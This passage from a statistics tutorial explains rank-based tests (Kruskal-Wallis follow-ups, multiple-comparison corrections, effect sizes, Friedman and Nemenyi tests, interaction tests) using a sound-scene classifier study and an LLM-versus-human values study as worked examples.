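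A pairwise Mann-Whitney test ranks only the scores from the two groups being compared. Its formula is the same as Dunn's, except that nᵢ + nⱼ replaces N.

The Dwass-Steel-Critchlow-Fligner procedure (DSCF) calculates the same z as the Mann-Whitney test but uses a stricter cut-off. According to SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, it multiplies z by √2 and compares the result with the studentised range distribution. That distribution describes the gap between the largest and smallest of k independent standard normal variables, so the cut-off accounts for all the pairwise comparisons at once.

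The table shows the results of the four tests on CNN6's 18 accuracies across the three devices. As before, the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of comparisons, here three.

| | A and B | A and C | B and C | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn, with Bonferroni | 2.05 | 2.81 | 0.76 | 2.39 |
| Conover-Iman | 2.72 | 3.73 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
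| Mann-Whitney, with Bonferroni | 2.24 | 2.56 | 0.96 | 2.39 |
| DSCF | 2.24 | 2.56 | 0.96 | 2.34 |

All four tests find a significant difference between devices A and C. Only Conover-Iman finds one between A and B, because its statistic is larger and its cut-off isn't corrected for the number of pairs.

### How a third group changes Dunn's comparison

The gap between two average ranks depends on more than the two groups. In terms of pairwise effects, it is

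R̄ᵢ − R̄ⱼ = (nᵢ + nⱼ)(wᵢⱼ − ½) + Σ nₗ(wᵢₗ − wⱼₗ)

where Σ is a sum over the other groups. The first term compares groups i and j directly, and a Mann-Whitney test uses nothing else. The sum measures how differently the two groups do against everyone else.

Suppose London and Paris have ten scores each, with no ties, and London's pairwise effect over Paris is 0.75. An analyst then adds ten scores from Vienna. The Vienna scores could all be higher than every London and Paris score, or they could lie close together in the middle, with eight London scores and two Paris scores above them.

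| Cities ranked together | Gap in average ranks | Dunn's z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Paris | 5 | 1.89 | 0.06 |
| With Vienna above both | 5 | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| With Vienna in the middle | 11 | 2.79 | 0.005 |

The London and Paris scores are the same in every row. When Vienna's scores are above both, the gap between the London and Paris ranks stays at 5, but V grows with N, so z falls. When Vienna's scores are between the other two cities' scores, they widen the gap.

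Dunn's test can find a difference even when the pairwise effect is exactly 0.5. In the earlier example, Vienna always scored 0.60 and Paris scored 0.40 or 0.80 with equal probability. With 700 scores from Helsinki in the data, Dunn's test would almost certainly find that Vienna scores higher than Paris, and with 700 from London it would find the reverse. Dinno's documentation for the R package *dunn.test* gives the null hypothesis of each comparison as a pairwise probability of one half. That is accurate if the distributions are shifted copies of one another, but not in general.

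With right/wrong scores, Dunn's z is the difference between two groups' accuracies divided by a standard error based on the overall accuracy of all the groups. A third group therefore affects only the standard error. For two cities with 420 clips each and accuracies of 95% and 91%, z is 2.27. Adding a third city of the same size with 50% accuracy reduces z to 1.41, because accuracies near 50% vary more by chance and Dunn's formula applies the average variation to every pair.

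### Which ranks should the follow-up use?

*Nonparametric Pairwise Multiple Comparisons in Independent Groups Using Dunn's Test* (Dinno, 2015) recommends Dunn's test as the follow-up to a significant Kruskal-Wallis test. *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023) calls Mann-Whitney tests inappropriate for this follow-up, because they rank the scores differently from the Kruskal-Wallis test.

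Someone who asks whether a model does better in London than in Paris wants an answer that doesn't depend on Vienna. Ranking all the cities together can make it depend on Vienna, though it also makes the follow-up more consistent with the Kruskal-Wallis statistic, H. Dunn justified the joint ranking as "a convenient approximation" to ranking each pair separately, which took longer by hand but is now quick on a computer.

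Joint ranking can still have more power for groups that are far apart. Dunn considered groups of equal size that don't overlap at all. With six large groups, joint ranking gives neighbouring groups a z a third as large as separate ranking does, but it gives a larger z to groups more than three places apart. In ordinary data the choice often makes little difference. In Dunn's example, which compared the occupational prestige of 383 hospital patients in three groups, z for one pair was −1.96 with joint ranks and −1.99 with separate ranks.

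In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) make the same objection to joint ranking for matched scores.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by testing each of m comparisons at a level of 5%/m. It works even when the comparisons overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

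Holm's method offers the same protection with at least as much power. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All comparisons before that one are significant.

The table shows the four largest gaps between cities for CNN6 trained on the device A clips. The p-values come from Dunn's test, assuming 420 independent clips per city.

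| Cities | Gap in points | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm and Paris | 11.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| London and Paris | 9.6 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Stockholm and Barcelona | 8.3 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 |
| Helsinki and Paris | 8.2 | 0.0105 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |

Six of the 15 pairs have p-values below 0.05, but only two remain significant after either correction. Holm's method would have given a different result from the other correction if the second-smallest p-value had been 0.0035. The two significant results depend on the clips being independent. If clips from the same location had a correlation of only 0.02, neither result would remain significant.

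The 83 locations form 3,403 pairs, so the Bonferroni level is about 0.000015, which requires a z of 4.33. With 30 clips per location and an accuracy of about 69%, two locations would have to differ by roughly 52 percentage points to count as significantly different. Without the correction, a gap of 23 or 24 points would be enough, but about 170 pairs would be significant by chance if all the locations were equally difficult.

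An analyst can avoid much of this loss by running fewer tests. Comparing each location with the overall accuracy takes 83 tests, instead of 3,403 for every pair of locations, and a gap of about 29 points is then enough to be significant. If the significant results will be inspected more closely anyway, the analyst can use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Dinno's software also offers. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any.

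A correction can work only if the individual p-values are right. Mansouri and Zhang (2018), in *Simultaneous Rank Tests in Analysis of Covariance Based on Pairwise Ranking*, report that separate ranking is generally preferred because it has strong control of the family-wise error rate, meaning that the rate is controlled whichever groups truly differ. Joint ranking has only weak control, which is guaranteed only when all the groups are the same.

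Suppose London and Paris have identical distributions, while a much larger third group has all its scores packed around their shared median. When all three groups are ranked together, nearly every London and Paris score falls near one end of the ranking or the other. The variance of the two cities' average ranks can then be up to three times what Dunn's formula assumes, and comparing them at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons can give a false positive 26% of the time. A Mann-Whitney test of the two cities alone would be unaffected.

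### Must the omnibus test be significant first?

Conover and Iman defend a two-stage procedure, in which the analyst compares pairs of groups only if the omnibus test is significant. If no groups differ, the analysis ends at the omnibus test 95% of the time, so the pairwise comparisons can be less strict. They cite simulations by Lin and Haseman, in which Mann-Whitney tests after a significant Kruskal-Wallis test balanced false positives and missed differences better than the stricter methods of Nemenyi and Dunn or Steel and Dwass.

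Requiring a significant omnibus test before comparing pairs of groups limits false positives only when all the groups are the same. If five cities are identical and the sixth is very different, H will nearly always be significant. The analyst then makes ten uncorrected comparisons among the five identical cities and has about a 29% chance of at least one false positive. With three groups, this problem hardly arises, because if one group differs, only one pair can still be identical.

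Conover and Iman's simulations could not reveal the weakness. The simulations compared four groups of 7 to 10 scores, and whenever real differences existed, only one pair of groups was identical. The method found a false difference in that pair in only 1.9% to 3.3% of runs, but this doesn't show what would happen with ten such pairs. Conover and Iman acknowledge that the level of the second-stage tests "has no real probabilistic meaning".

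Pairwise tests with their own correction are valid without a significant H, and requiring one can hide a real difference. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 68% in four cities, 73% in a fifth and 63% in a sixth, with 420 independent clips from each. The four average cities make the omnibus test less sensitive, so H is only 9.65 and the p-value is 0.09. But the gap between the best and worst cities has a p-value of 0.03 even after multiplying by 15 for the Bonferroni correction.

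The Kruskal-Wallis test can also be significant when no pairwise comparison is. When accuracy is 71.2% in three cities and 64.8% in the other three, H has a p-value of 0.04. Each of the nine gaps between a 71.2% city and a 64.8% city has an uncorrected p-value of 0.047, so none is significant after correction. The data then show that the cities differ, but don't identify which pairs do.

An omnibus test is therefore necessary before uncorrected comparisons, though it gives full protection only with three groups. Before corrected comparisons it is optional.

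### Six language models and a restaurant bill

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) used the whole procedure in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They gave 30 tasks, such as choosing a flight or adding a tip to a bill, to 100 people in the United States and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model did each task 100 times.

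For each of the eight tasks with numerical answers, the researchers ran a Kruskal-Wallis test on the seven groups, then Mann-Whitney tests on all 21 pairs, with Holm corrections at both stages. For the other 22 tasks, they used Fisher's exact test, which compares the frequencies of different answers. The test across all seven groups was significant for all 30 tasks. In 21 tasks, every model differed significantly from the people.

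The bill was one of those 21. The average tips were:

| | Average tip |
|---|---|
| People | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 | 18.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0% |

All six models differed from the people with a corrected p-value below 0.001, although the gap was 10.1 points for GPT-3.5 and only 0.2 for Gemini. The significant result for Gemini may still be correct. With 100 answers in each group and few ties, a p-value that small requires a pairwise effect of at least 0.63 in one direction, so the two distributions clearly differ. But they may differ mainly in shape, or by a small amount that recurs in most answers.

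The price in the prompt was $320 before tax and $352 with tax. An 18% tip on $352 equals a 19.8% tip on $320. If one group always tipped 18% on $352 and another always tipped 20% on $320, the pairwise effect would be 1, even though the tips would differ by only 64 cents.

In another task, the respondents chose three members for a hiring committee. Arunasalam and colleagues write that people and models performed similarly, choosing on average two people of colour and one woman, but all six models differed significantly from the people. In a third task, respondents divided ten students into two study groups. The groups' average test scores differed by 6.2 points for people and by 17.2 to 28.0 points for five of the models. These results are also significant, but the gaps are large. A reader could not tell from the p-values alone which finding matters more.

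### Measures of effect size

Epsilon-squared is the between-group share of the variation in ranks:

ε² = H/(N − 1)

It runs from 0 to 1, but chance alone makes it positive, with an average of (k − 1)/(N − 1) if the groups don't differ. Eta-squared removes this excess:

η² = (H − k + 1)/(N − k)

For CNN6's 18 accuracies, ε² is 0.50 and η² is 0.43. The two are almost equal when there are thousands of scores and few groups. In an ordinary analysis of variance, the names are usually swapped, so that eta-squared is the uncorrected share and epsilon-squared is the corrected one. A paper should therefore include the formula used.

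Both measures depend on the group sizes, which determine how much of the total variation a group can contribute. In the earlier example with accuracies of 70%, 58% and 53% on the three devices, ε² is about 0.013 with 2,300, 200 and 200 clips, and 0.021 with 900 from each, although the largest gap is 17 points in both cases.

ε² also depends on the unit of analysis. An ε² of 0.02 would count as small by the usual rules of thumb, yet here the error rate rises from 30% to 47%. Nearly all the variation between clips is noise, because whether a network gets a single clip right is largely unpredictable. Averaging the clips removes most of this noise, so CNN6's 18 accuracies give an ε² of 0.50 for a similar gap between devices.

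The pairwise effect of one group over another does not depend on the other groups or on the sample sizes. For right/wrong scores, a 17-point gap in accuracy gives an effect of 0.585, which few readers will recognise as a large difference.

For accuracies, the plain gap is the clearest measure. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is

(pᵢ − pⱼ) ± 1.96 × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ)

if the clips are independent and the groups are not matched. The gap of 17 points between devices A and C has an interval from 10 to 24 points with 2,300 and 200 clips, and from 13 to 21 points with 900 each. If an analyst reports several gaps, replacing 1.96 with the Bonferroni cut-off gives intervals that are all correct together at least 95% of the time.

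### Did the sound study find a large effect?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues concluded from significant test results that city and device have large effects, but significance doesn't show that an effect is large. Their published accuracies are better evidence of effect size.

The averages suggest that the device has a large effect. CNN6 averages 68% across the six cities on device A, 58% on device B and 53% on device C. The 15-point drop from A to C would matter to anyone using the classifier on a phone.

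The evidence about cities is weaker. With 420 clips per city, ε² for CNN6 would be only 0.007. The gap between Stockholm and Paris is 11 points, with an interval from 5 to 17 if the clips are independent, or from −1 to 24 if clips from the same location have a correlation of 0.1. Both intervals overstate the evidence for a difference, because Stockholm and Paris are the best and worst of six cities. If all six were equally difficult, the largest gap would still average about 6 points with independent clips, and 11 or 12 points with that correlation.

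### Why the spread across cities is too large

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each network's six city accuracies. For the networks trained on device A clips, it ranges from 3.9 to 5.4 points. This spread includes both real differences between cities and sampling noise.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that, on average,

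observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

where the observed variance divides the squared distances from the mean by k − 1. If a network's true accuracy were 67% everywhere, the true variance would be zero. The observed standard deviation would still be about 2.3 points with 420 independent clips per city and 8.6 points with 30 clips per location, roughly the numbers in the sound study. Among 83 such locations, accuracies would typically range from about 46% to 88%.

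To estimate the true variance, Lum and colleagues subtract the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ from the observed variance and replace a negative result with zero.

The table applies this correction to the city accuracies. All values are standard deviations in percentage points. The reported values were calculated with a divisor of 6 instead of 5, which makes them slightly too small, so the second row shows them recalculated with 5 before the correction. The last row multiplies the sampling variance by 3.9, the design effect for a correlation of 0.1 within locations.

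| | FFNN | TDNN | CNN6 | CNN10 | CNN14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Dividing by 5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Corrected, independent clips | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Corrected, correlated clips | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

If the clips are independent, the correction barely changes the reported values, because dividing by 6 had already offset most of the noise. If they are correlated, it removes much of the spread, and all of it for CNN6. The sampling variance may be slightly too high in both rows, since each published accuracy is averaged over five training runs, which removes some of the noise. The estimates are also rough because they come from only six cities.

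The correction matters much more for the phones, which have about 30 test clips per city. CNN6's accuracies seem far more uneven on the phones, with reported standard deviations of 4.2 points on device A, 9.7 on device B and 8.8 on device C. Correcting for independent clips reduces these to 4.1, 5.8 and 3.6. The data therefore provide little evidence that the phones make CNN6 less consistent across cities.

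Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in every measure of spread they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. Dividing a fixed test set into more groups makes the bias worse because each group has fewer items. This casts doubt on the sound study's conclusion that location matters more than city, because the locations are much smaller groups and their scores would spread out more even if location had no effect. The study measured locations by F1 score, whose variance is not pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ, so a correction would need another estimate of the noise, perhaps from resampling.

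An analyst can get a confidence interval for the spread by bootstrapping the clips within each group. But the original accuracies already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. They simulated 100 groups with 5,000 items in total and a true accuracy of 80% in every group. In 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals never contained the true between-group variance of zero when the sampling variance was subtracted once or not at all, but contained it more than 99% of the time when it was subtracted twice.

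They also tested a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to vary clearly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for race and age both included zero. Some groups were very small, and the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

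## What can the test say about differences between models?

Researchers can also run the Kruskal-Wallis test with the models as the groups, to check whether some models are better than others. But models usually answer the same test items, so their scores are matched, and the Kruskal-Wallis test does not use this matching.

Suppose one network scores 1 point lower than CNN6 in every city, and another scores 2 points lower. The table shows the accuracies in per cent, with their ranks among all 18 in brackets.

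| | CNN6 | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 64.8 (6) | 63.8 (5) | 62.8 (4) |
| Helsinki | 70.2 (13) | 69.2 (10) | 68.2 (8) |
| London | 71.6 (16) | 70.6 (14) | 69.6 (11) |
| Paris | 62.0 (3) | 61.0 (2) | 60.0 (1) |
| Stockholm | 73.1 (18) | 72.1 (17) | 71.1 (15) |
| Vienna | 69.9 (12) | 68.9 (9) | 67.9 (7) |
| Average rank | 11.33 | 9.50 | 7.67 |

H is 1.42, with a p-value of 0.49. The three networks rank in the same order in all six cities, but the cities differ by up to 11 points, and the test treats those differences as noise.

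### The Friedman test

The Friedman test removes the differences between cities by ranking the models separately within each one. Each city is then a block, meaning a set of scores that belong together. With b blocks and k models, the statistic is

Q = 12b/(k(k + 1)) × Σ (R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

where R̄ⱼ is the average rank of model j and Σ is a sum over the models. In the example, the average ranks are 3, 2 and 1, so Q = 6 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 12. With two degrees of freedom, the chi-squared p-value is 0.0025.

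Under the null hypothesis, every order of the models within a block is equally likely. Three models have 6 possible orders, so six cities have 6⁶, or 46,656, possible sets of rankings. All the cities agree in only 6 of these, so the exact p-value is 0.00013, much smaller than the approximate one.

Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* that the Friedman test remains valid when scores within a block depend on one another. The blocks themselves must be independent. With cities as blocks, the procedure tests whether one model would also tend to perform better in other cities like these.

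Matching across groups usually makes H too small, whereas clustering within a group makes it too large. If the ranks of any two models' scores in the same block have correlation ρ, H averages about (k − 1)(1 − ρ) under the null hypothesis instead of k − 1. With three models and a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 5% test would give false positives only about 0.25% of the time and miss many real differences.

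For CNN6's 18 accuracies on three devices, Q is 9.0 and the p-value is 0.011 (0.008 from the exact distribution). This is close to the Kruskal-Wallis result because device A's lead is large compared with the differences between cities. But the within-city ranks don't show how much the two phones, B and C, differ in accuracy. Each phone is more accurate than the other in three cities, so their average ranks are equal, even though device B leads by 7 to 14 points in its three cities and device C leads by at most 2 in the others.

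### Clips as blocks

When models classify the same clips, each clip can be a block. For right/wrong scores, the Friedman test with a correction for ties is called Cochran's Q test. Clips that every model gets right or every model gets wrong don't affect its result.

With two models, Cochran's Q test becomes McNemar's test. If only the first model gets n₁ clips right and only the second gets n₂ right, the chi-squared statistic is (n₁ − n₂)²/(n₁ + n₂), with one degree of freedom.

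CNN6's accuracy is one percentage point higher than CNN10's on the 2,518 device A clips, a difference of about 25 clips. If exactly one of the two models is right on 251 clips, CNN6 on 138 and CNN10 on 113, McNemar's statistic is 2.5 and the p-value is 0.11. If exactly one is right on only 75 clips, CNN6 on 50 and CNN10 on 25, the statistic is 8.3 and the p-value is 0.004. The Kruskal-Wallis test would give an H of about 0.6 in both cases, because it uses only the two accuracies.

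The published accuracies don't show how often the networks disagree. A researcher who saves each network's result for each clip can count the disagreements and use McNemar's test, although the test still assumes that different clips are independent.

### Demšar's case for ranks

The Friedman test became a standard way to compare machine-learning methods after Demšar (2006) recommended it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Demšar examined 174 papers from five years of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The papers that tested for significance relied almost entirely on t-tests between pairs of methods, and few corrected for the number of tests.

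Demšar mainly argues that scores from unrelated datasets may not be comparable. A two-point gain in diagnosing a disease may not be equivalent to a two-point gain in recognising flowers, so their average has little meaning. One extreme dataset can also dominate an average. Analysis of variance also assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the differences between methods vary by similar amounts, which is hard to check with a handful of datasets. Ranking the methods within each dataset avoids these problems.

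In this approach, the sample size is the number of datasets. Repeated training or cross-validation (splitting a dataset in several ways for training and testing) only makes each dataset's score more reliable.

Demšar also objects to counting only the datasets on which one method wins significantly. Suppose one method beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of those wins, but not all 1,000.

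The worked example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. With rank 1 for the best, their average ranks are 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14, which gives a Q of 9.28. Demšar prefers a version of the test by Iman and Davenport, because the chi-squared approximation is too cautious:

F = (b − 1)Q/(b(k − 1) − Q)

Here F is 3.69, above the 5% cut-off of 2.85.

The argument about comparability is weaker for strata of one test set. Every city in the sound study has the same ten classes of scene and about the same number of clips, so a five-point difference means much the same in Paris as in Vienna, and an analyst can use the differences themselves. CNN6 beats TDNN by an average of 11.3 points per city, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 19.3 using the t distribution. Its average lead over CNN10 is 1.0 point, with an interval from −2.8 to 4.7. With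 only six cities, these intervals depend on the differences being roughly normal, but unlike Q, they show how large the gaps could be.

### Which models differ?

Demšar's follow-up for comparing every pair of models is the Nemenyi test. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6b))

The value of q allows for the number of pairs. It is 2.569 for four models and 2.728 for five, at the 5% level.

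In the C4.5 example, the critical difference is 1.25 and the largest gap in average rank is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly. If the researcher had planned only to compare each of the three tuned versions with the default, there would be three comparisons instead of six. The critical difference would fall to 1.16, and the best tuned version would be significantly better than the default.

The formula relies on a normal approximation. Eisinga and colleagues provide a quick way to calculate exact p-values for each pair, and find that the approximation works well except for very small p-values, which matter when a researcher corrects for many comparisons.

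A more serious objection to the Nemenyi test, from Benavoli and colleagues, is that its result for two models depends on which other models are in the study. The objection applies to any follow-up test that compares these average ranks. In one of their examples, A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on another ten, so the two models perform equally well overall. Adding three other models moves their average ranks to 2 and 3.5, a significant difference, because two of the added models score between A and B on the first ten datasets but beat both on the rest.

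Adding models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a sign test, which only counts wins, detected B's advantage over A 94% of the time. With three much better models added to the comparison, the test based on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time. The extra models left the gap in rank between A and B unchanged but more than doubled the gap needed for significance.

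The table ranks the sound study's five networks within each city by their accuracy after training on device A clips. Higher ranks are better.

| | FFNN | TDNN | CNN6 | CNN10 | CNN14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Helsinki | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| London | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Stockholm | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Vienna | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
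| Average rank | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.33 |

Q is 16.0, with a p-value of 0.003, so the networks don't all perform equally well. CNN6 and TDNN are 2.33 ranks apart, just below the critical difference of 2.49, so the gap isn't significant. Without FFNN, a weaker network, the gap falls to 2.00 but the critical difference falls to 1.91, and CNN6 is significantly better than TDNN. The significance of the gap therefore depends on whether the comparison includes FFNN.

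Researchers could exploit this, even unintentionally. Benavoli and colleagues describe a paper that compares an existing method with a new one and several weaker variants of the new one. Where the new method wins, the variants can also beat the existing method and push it further down the ranking. Where the new method loses, it still ranks just one place behind the existing method. Adding the variants therefore shifts the gap in average rank in the new method's favour.

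They recommend comparing each pair of models with a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and correcting for the number of pairs. The signed-rank test ranks the differences between two models by size and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. It has more power than the sign test but assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre.

With few blocks, following this advice can make a significant result impossible. CNN6 beats TDNN in all six cities, but the smallest p-value either test can give with six cities is 2/64, or 0.031. Five networks form ten pairs, so the Bonferroni level is 0.005, which would take at least nine cities to reach. An analyst with only six should choose one or two comparisons in advance, or report the differences with their intervals.

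### Giving large wins more weight

A win by 0.01 points and a win by 50 points count equally in the Friedman test. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, propose weighting each rank by the size of the differences. On each dataset, rank 1 is the best, and a model's weight is

w = (best score − worst score)/(its score − worst score)

The best model has a weight of 1, and worse models have larger weights. The worst model's weight would require division by zero, so the method instead takes the next largest weight and adds the widest gap between neighbouring weights. A model's overall score is the average of rank times weight, and lower is better. The p-value comes from shuffling the scores within each dataset.

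One of the paper's six invented scenarios has three models with accuracies of 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.2% on 30 easy datasets. On ten hard datasets, they score 94%, 40% and 35%. Ordinary ranks rate the third model best because it wins on the easy datasets. The weighted scores are 7.0, 8.9 and 17.7, where lower is better, so the first model wins, as most users would want.

However, the weights depend only on where a score lies between the best and the worst on that dataset. Accuracies of 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.2% get the same weights as accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%. With only two models, the better one always gets a weight of 1 and the worse one a weight of 4, so the method only counts wins.

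A near tie for last place can also dominate the average. If three models score 90%, 40.1% and 40.0% on a dataset, the method gives the lower two 1,000 and 2,997. If they tied exactly and ties were given average ranks, each would get only 5. Rajabinasab and colleagues describe the method as robust to a few anomalous results, but that seems doubtful given these numbers. They advise using signed-rank tests with Holm's correction to decide which differences are significant. When scores are comparable across blocks, an ordinary average difference reflects the size of the differences more directly.

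### Missing scores and repeated runs

The Friedman test needs a score for every model in every block, but the Skillings-Mack test allows gaps. As Chatfield and Mander (2009) explain in *The Skillings–Mack test (Friedman test when there are missing data)*, the test ranks the models that have a score in a block, subtracts the block's average rank from each rank, and enters zero for any missing model. It then multiplies these values by √(12/(m + 1)), where m is the number of models with a score in the block, because ranks in a smaller block cover a narrower range. The final statistic also accounts for how often each pair of models appears in the same block. When no scores are missing, it equals the Friedman statistic.

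The Skillings-Mack test assumes that scores are missing by design or completely at random, which is often doubtful for benchmarks. beam's *Skillings-Mack*, a documentation page for benchmarking software, lists time-outs and errors among the reasons for missing scores. If a model times out mainly on datasets where it would have done badly, leaving those scores out makes it look better than it is. The page also notes that the test gives only an overall result. To compare pairs of models with the Nemenyi test, the analyst can use only the datasets on which every model ran.

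Other researchers have several scores for each model and block, such as one from each of five training runs. Versions of the Friedman test can use all of these scores, but Demšar warns that they must be independent, and scores from overlapping training sets are not. Scores from separate training runs on the same data are closer to independent, but each run is scored on every city, so an unusually good run can raise a network's scores in all the blocks at once. Averaging the runs first, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

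### Do models have different weak spots?

A Friedman test cannot show whether models have different strengths and weaknesses, because it tests whether some models tend to rank higher than others across all strata. If CNN10 were better in half the cities and CNN6 in the other half, their average ranks would be equal. Detecting this pattern requires a test for an interaction between model and stratum.

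Separate Kruskal-Wallis tests of each model don't show whether the models differ in how their scores vary by city, because H doesn't depend on which cities have the higher scores. If the Stockholm and Barcelona groups are equal in size, swapping their scores in TDNN's results would leave TDNN's H unchanged but remove much of the contrast with CNN6.

Comparing the models' p-values doesn't work either, as the imaginary trials from Greenland and colleagues showed. Even p-values as far apart as 0.2 and 0.005 can come from results that don't differ significantly. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that these p-values correspond to z values of 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from independent experiments of the same size, z for the difference between the two results is only 1.08, with a p-value of 0.28.

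### A logistic model

For right/wrong scores, the usual way to test an interaction is a logistic model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = constant + model effect + city effect + interaction

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. Without the interaction, the ratio of two networks' odds would be the same in every city. The analyst fits the regression with and without the interaction terms and tests whether they improve the fit more than chance would. The test has (models − 1) × (strata − 1) degrees of freedom, which is five for two networks and six cities.

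The table shows the ratio of the odds in each city for the networks trained on device A clips.

| | CNN6 over TDNN | CNN6 over CNN10 |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Helsinki | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| London | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Paris | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Stockholm | 3.02 | 1.26 |
| Vienna | 1.69 | 0.82 |

If each network had classified its own 420 independent clips per city, the test statistic would be about 25 (p = 0.0001) for CNN6 and TDNN, and 6.4 (p = 0.27) for CNN6 and CNN10. Without Stockholm, the statistic for CNN6 and TDNN would fall to 4.2 (p = 0.38).

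Because the networks classified the same clips, these figures could understate the evidence. If CNN6's and CNN10's results on a clip have a correlation of 0.5, their statistic doubles to about 13, with a p-value of 0.025. Clustering by location has the opposite effect. If the difference between CNN6 and TDNN varies between locations, with a design effect of 3.9, their statistic falls to 6.5 and the p-value rises to 0.26. A full analysis would need to allow for both kinds of dependence, for example with random effects for clips and locations.

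The result of an interaction test can also depend on how the analyst measures differences. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* raises this problem for medical trials. Suppose one model's accuracy is 50% in one city and 90% in another. If a second model's odds of being correct are 1.5 times as high in both cities, its accuracies are 60% and 93.1%. The odds ratio is the same in both cities, so there is no interaction on that measure, but the accuracy gain is 10 percentage points in the first city and 3.1 in the second.

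When the better model changes from city to city, the interaction does not depend on the scale. It appears in odds, points or any other measure that keeps scores in the same order. CNN6 and CNN10 show this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence for an interaction is stronger with CNN6 and TDNN, at least on the recorded clips, but CNN6 is better in all six cities, so a developer would choose it over TDNN either way.

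Interaction tests also need a lot of data. With two models, two strata and equal numbers of clips, the difference between the models' gaps in the two strata has twice the standard error of the average gap. An evaluator therefore needs about four times as many clips to detect an interaction as large as the average gap as to detect the average gap itself. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* notes that medical researchers sometimes use a 10% significance level because interaction tests have low power, and advises agreeing on the level in advance.

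### Did the sound study find different biases?

None of the Kruskal-Wallis tests by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues supports their conclusion that the architectures have different biases, because each test used results from only one architecture. The order of the cities differs between architectures, but some of these differences would arise by chance even if every architecture had the same strengths.

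The paper calls TDNN the most interesting case because London and Stockholm swap places as its best and worst cities between device A and device B. The gap between the two cities changes by 42 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13 if the clips are independent, and the p-value is 0.0008. But with 15 pairs of cities, two phones and five architectures, there were 150 such changes to choose from. A Bonferroni correction for all 150 raises the p-value to 0.13.

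The researchers could have tested their claim by applying the Kruskal-Wallis test to differences in accuracy. For each location, they could have subtracted TDNN's accuracy from CNN6's, then compared these 83 differences across the six cities. Any difficulty that affects both networks equally would cancel out, and each location would count once. A significant result would suggest that CNN6's advantage varies by city, provided the cities have similar mixes of scenes.

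Their conclusion was about architectures, though, and a network might have different weak spots if it were trained again. To check this, they could subtract accuracy in Vienna from accuracy in Stockholm for each of the 25 training runs and compare the five architectures on this difference. The result would apply only to those clips and those two cities, and they would have to choose the cities before seeing the scores.

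### Interactions between ranks

Some rank tests for interactions use the original scores. The analyst ranks all the scores together and checks whether the gap between the models' average ranks differs between strata. Brunner and colleagues show how this can mislead when the groups differ in size.

The simulation has four groups of normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The groups are defined by two factors, which we can call model and device. The first model averages 10 on one device and 9 on the other, while the second averages 9 and 8. The models differ by one point on both devices, so there is no interaction in the means.

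| | p-value for the interaction |
|---|---|
| Equal groups of 25, ranks | 0.95 |
| Groups of 10, 20, 20 and 50, ranks | 0.0065 |
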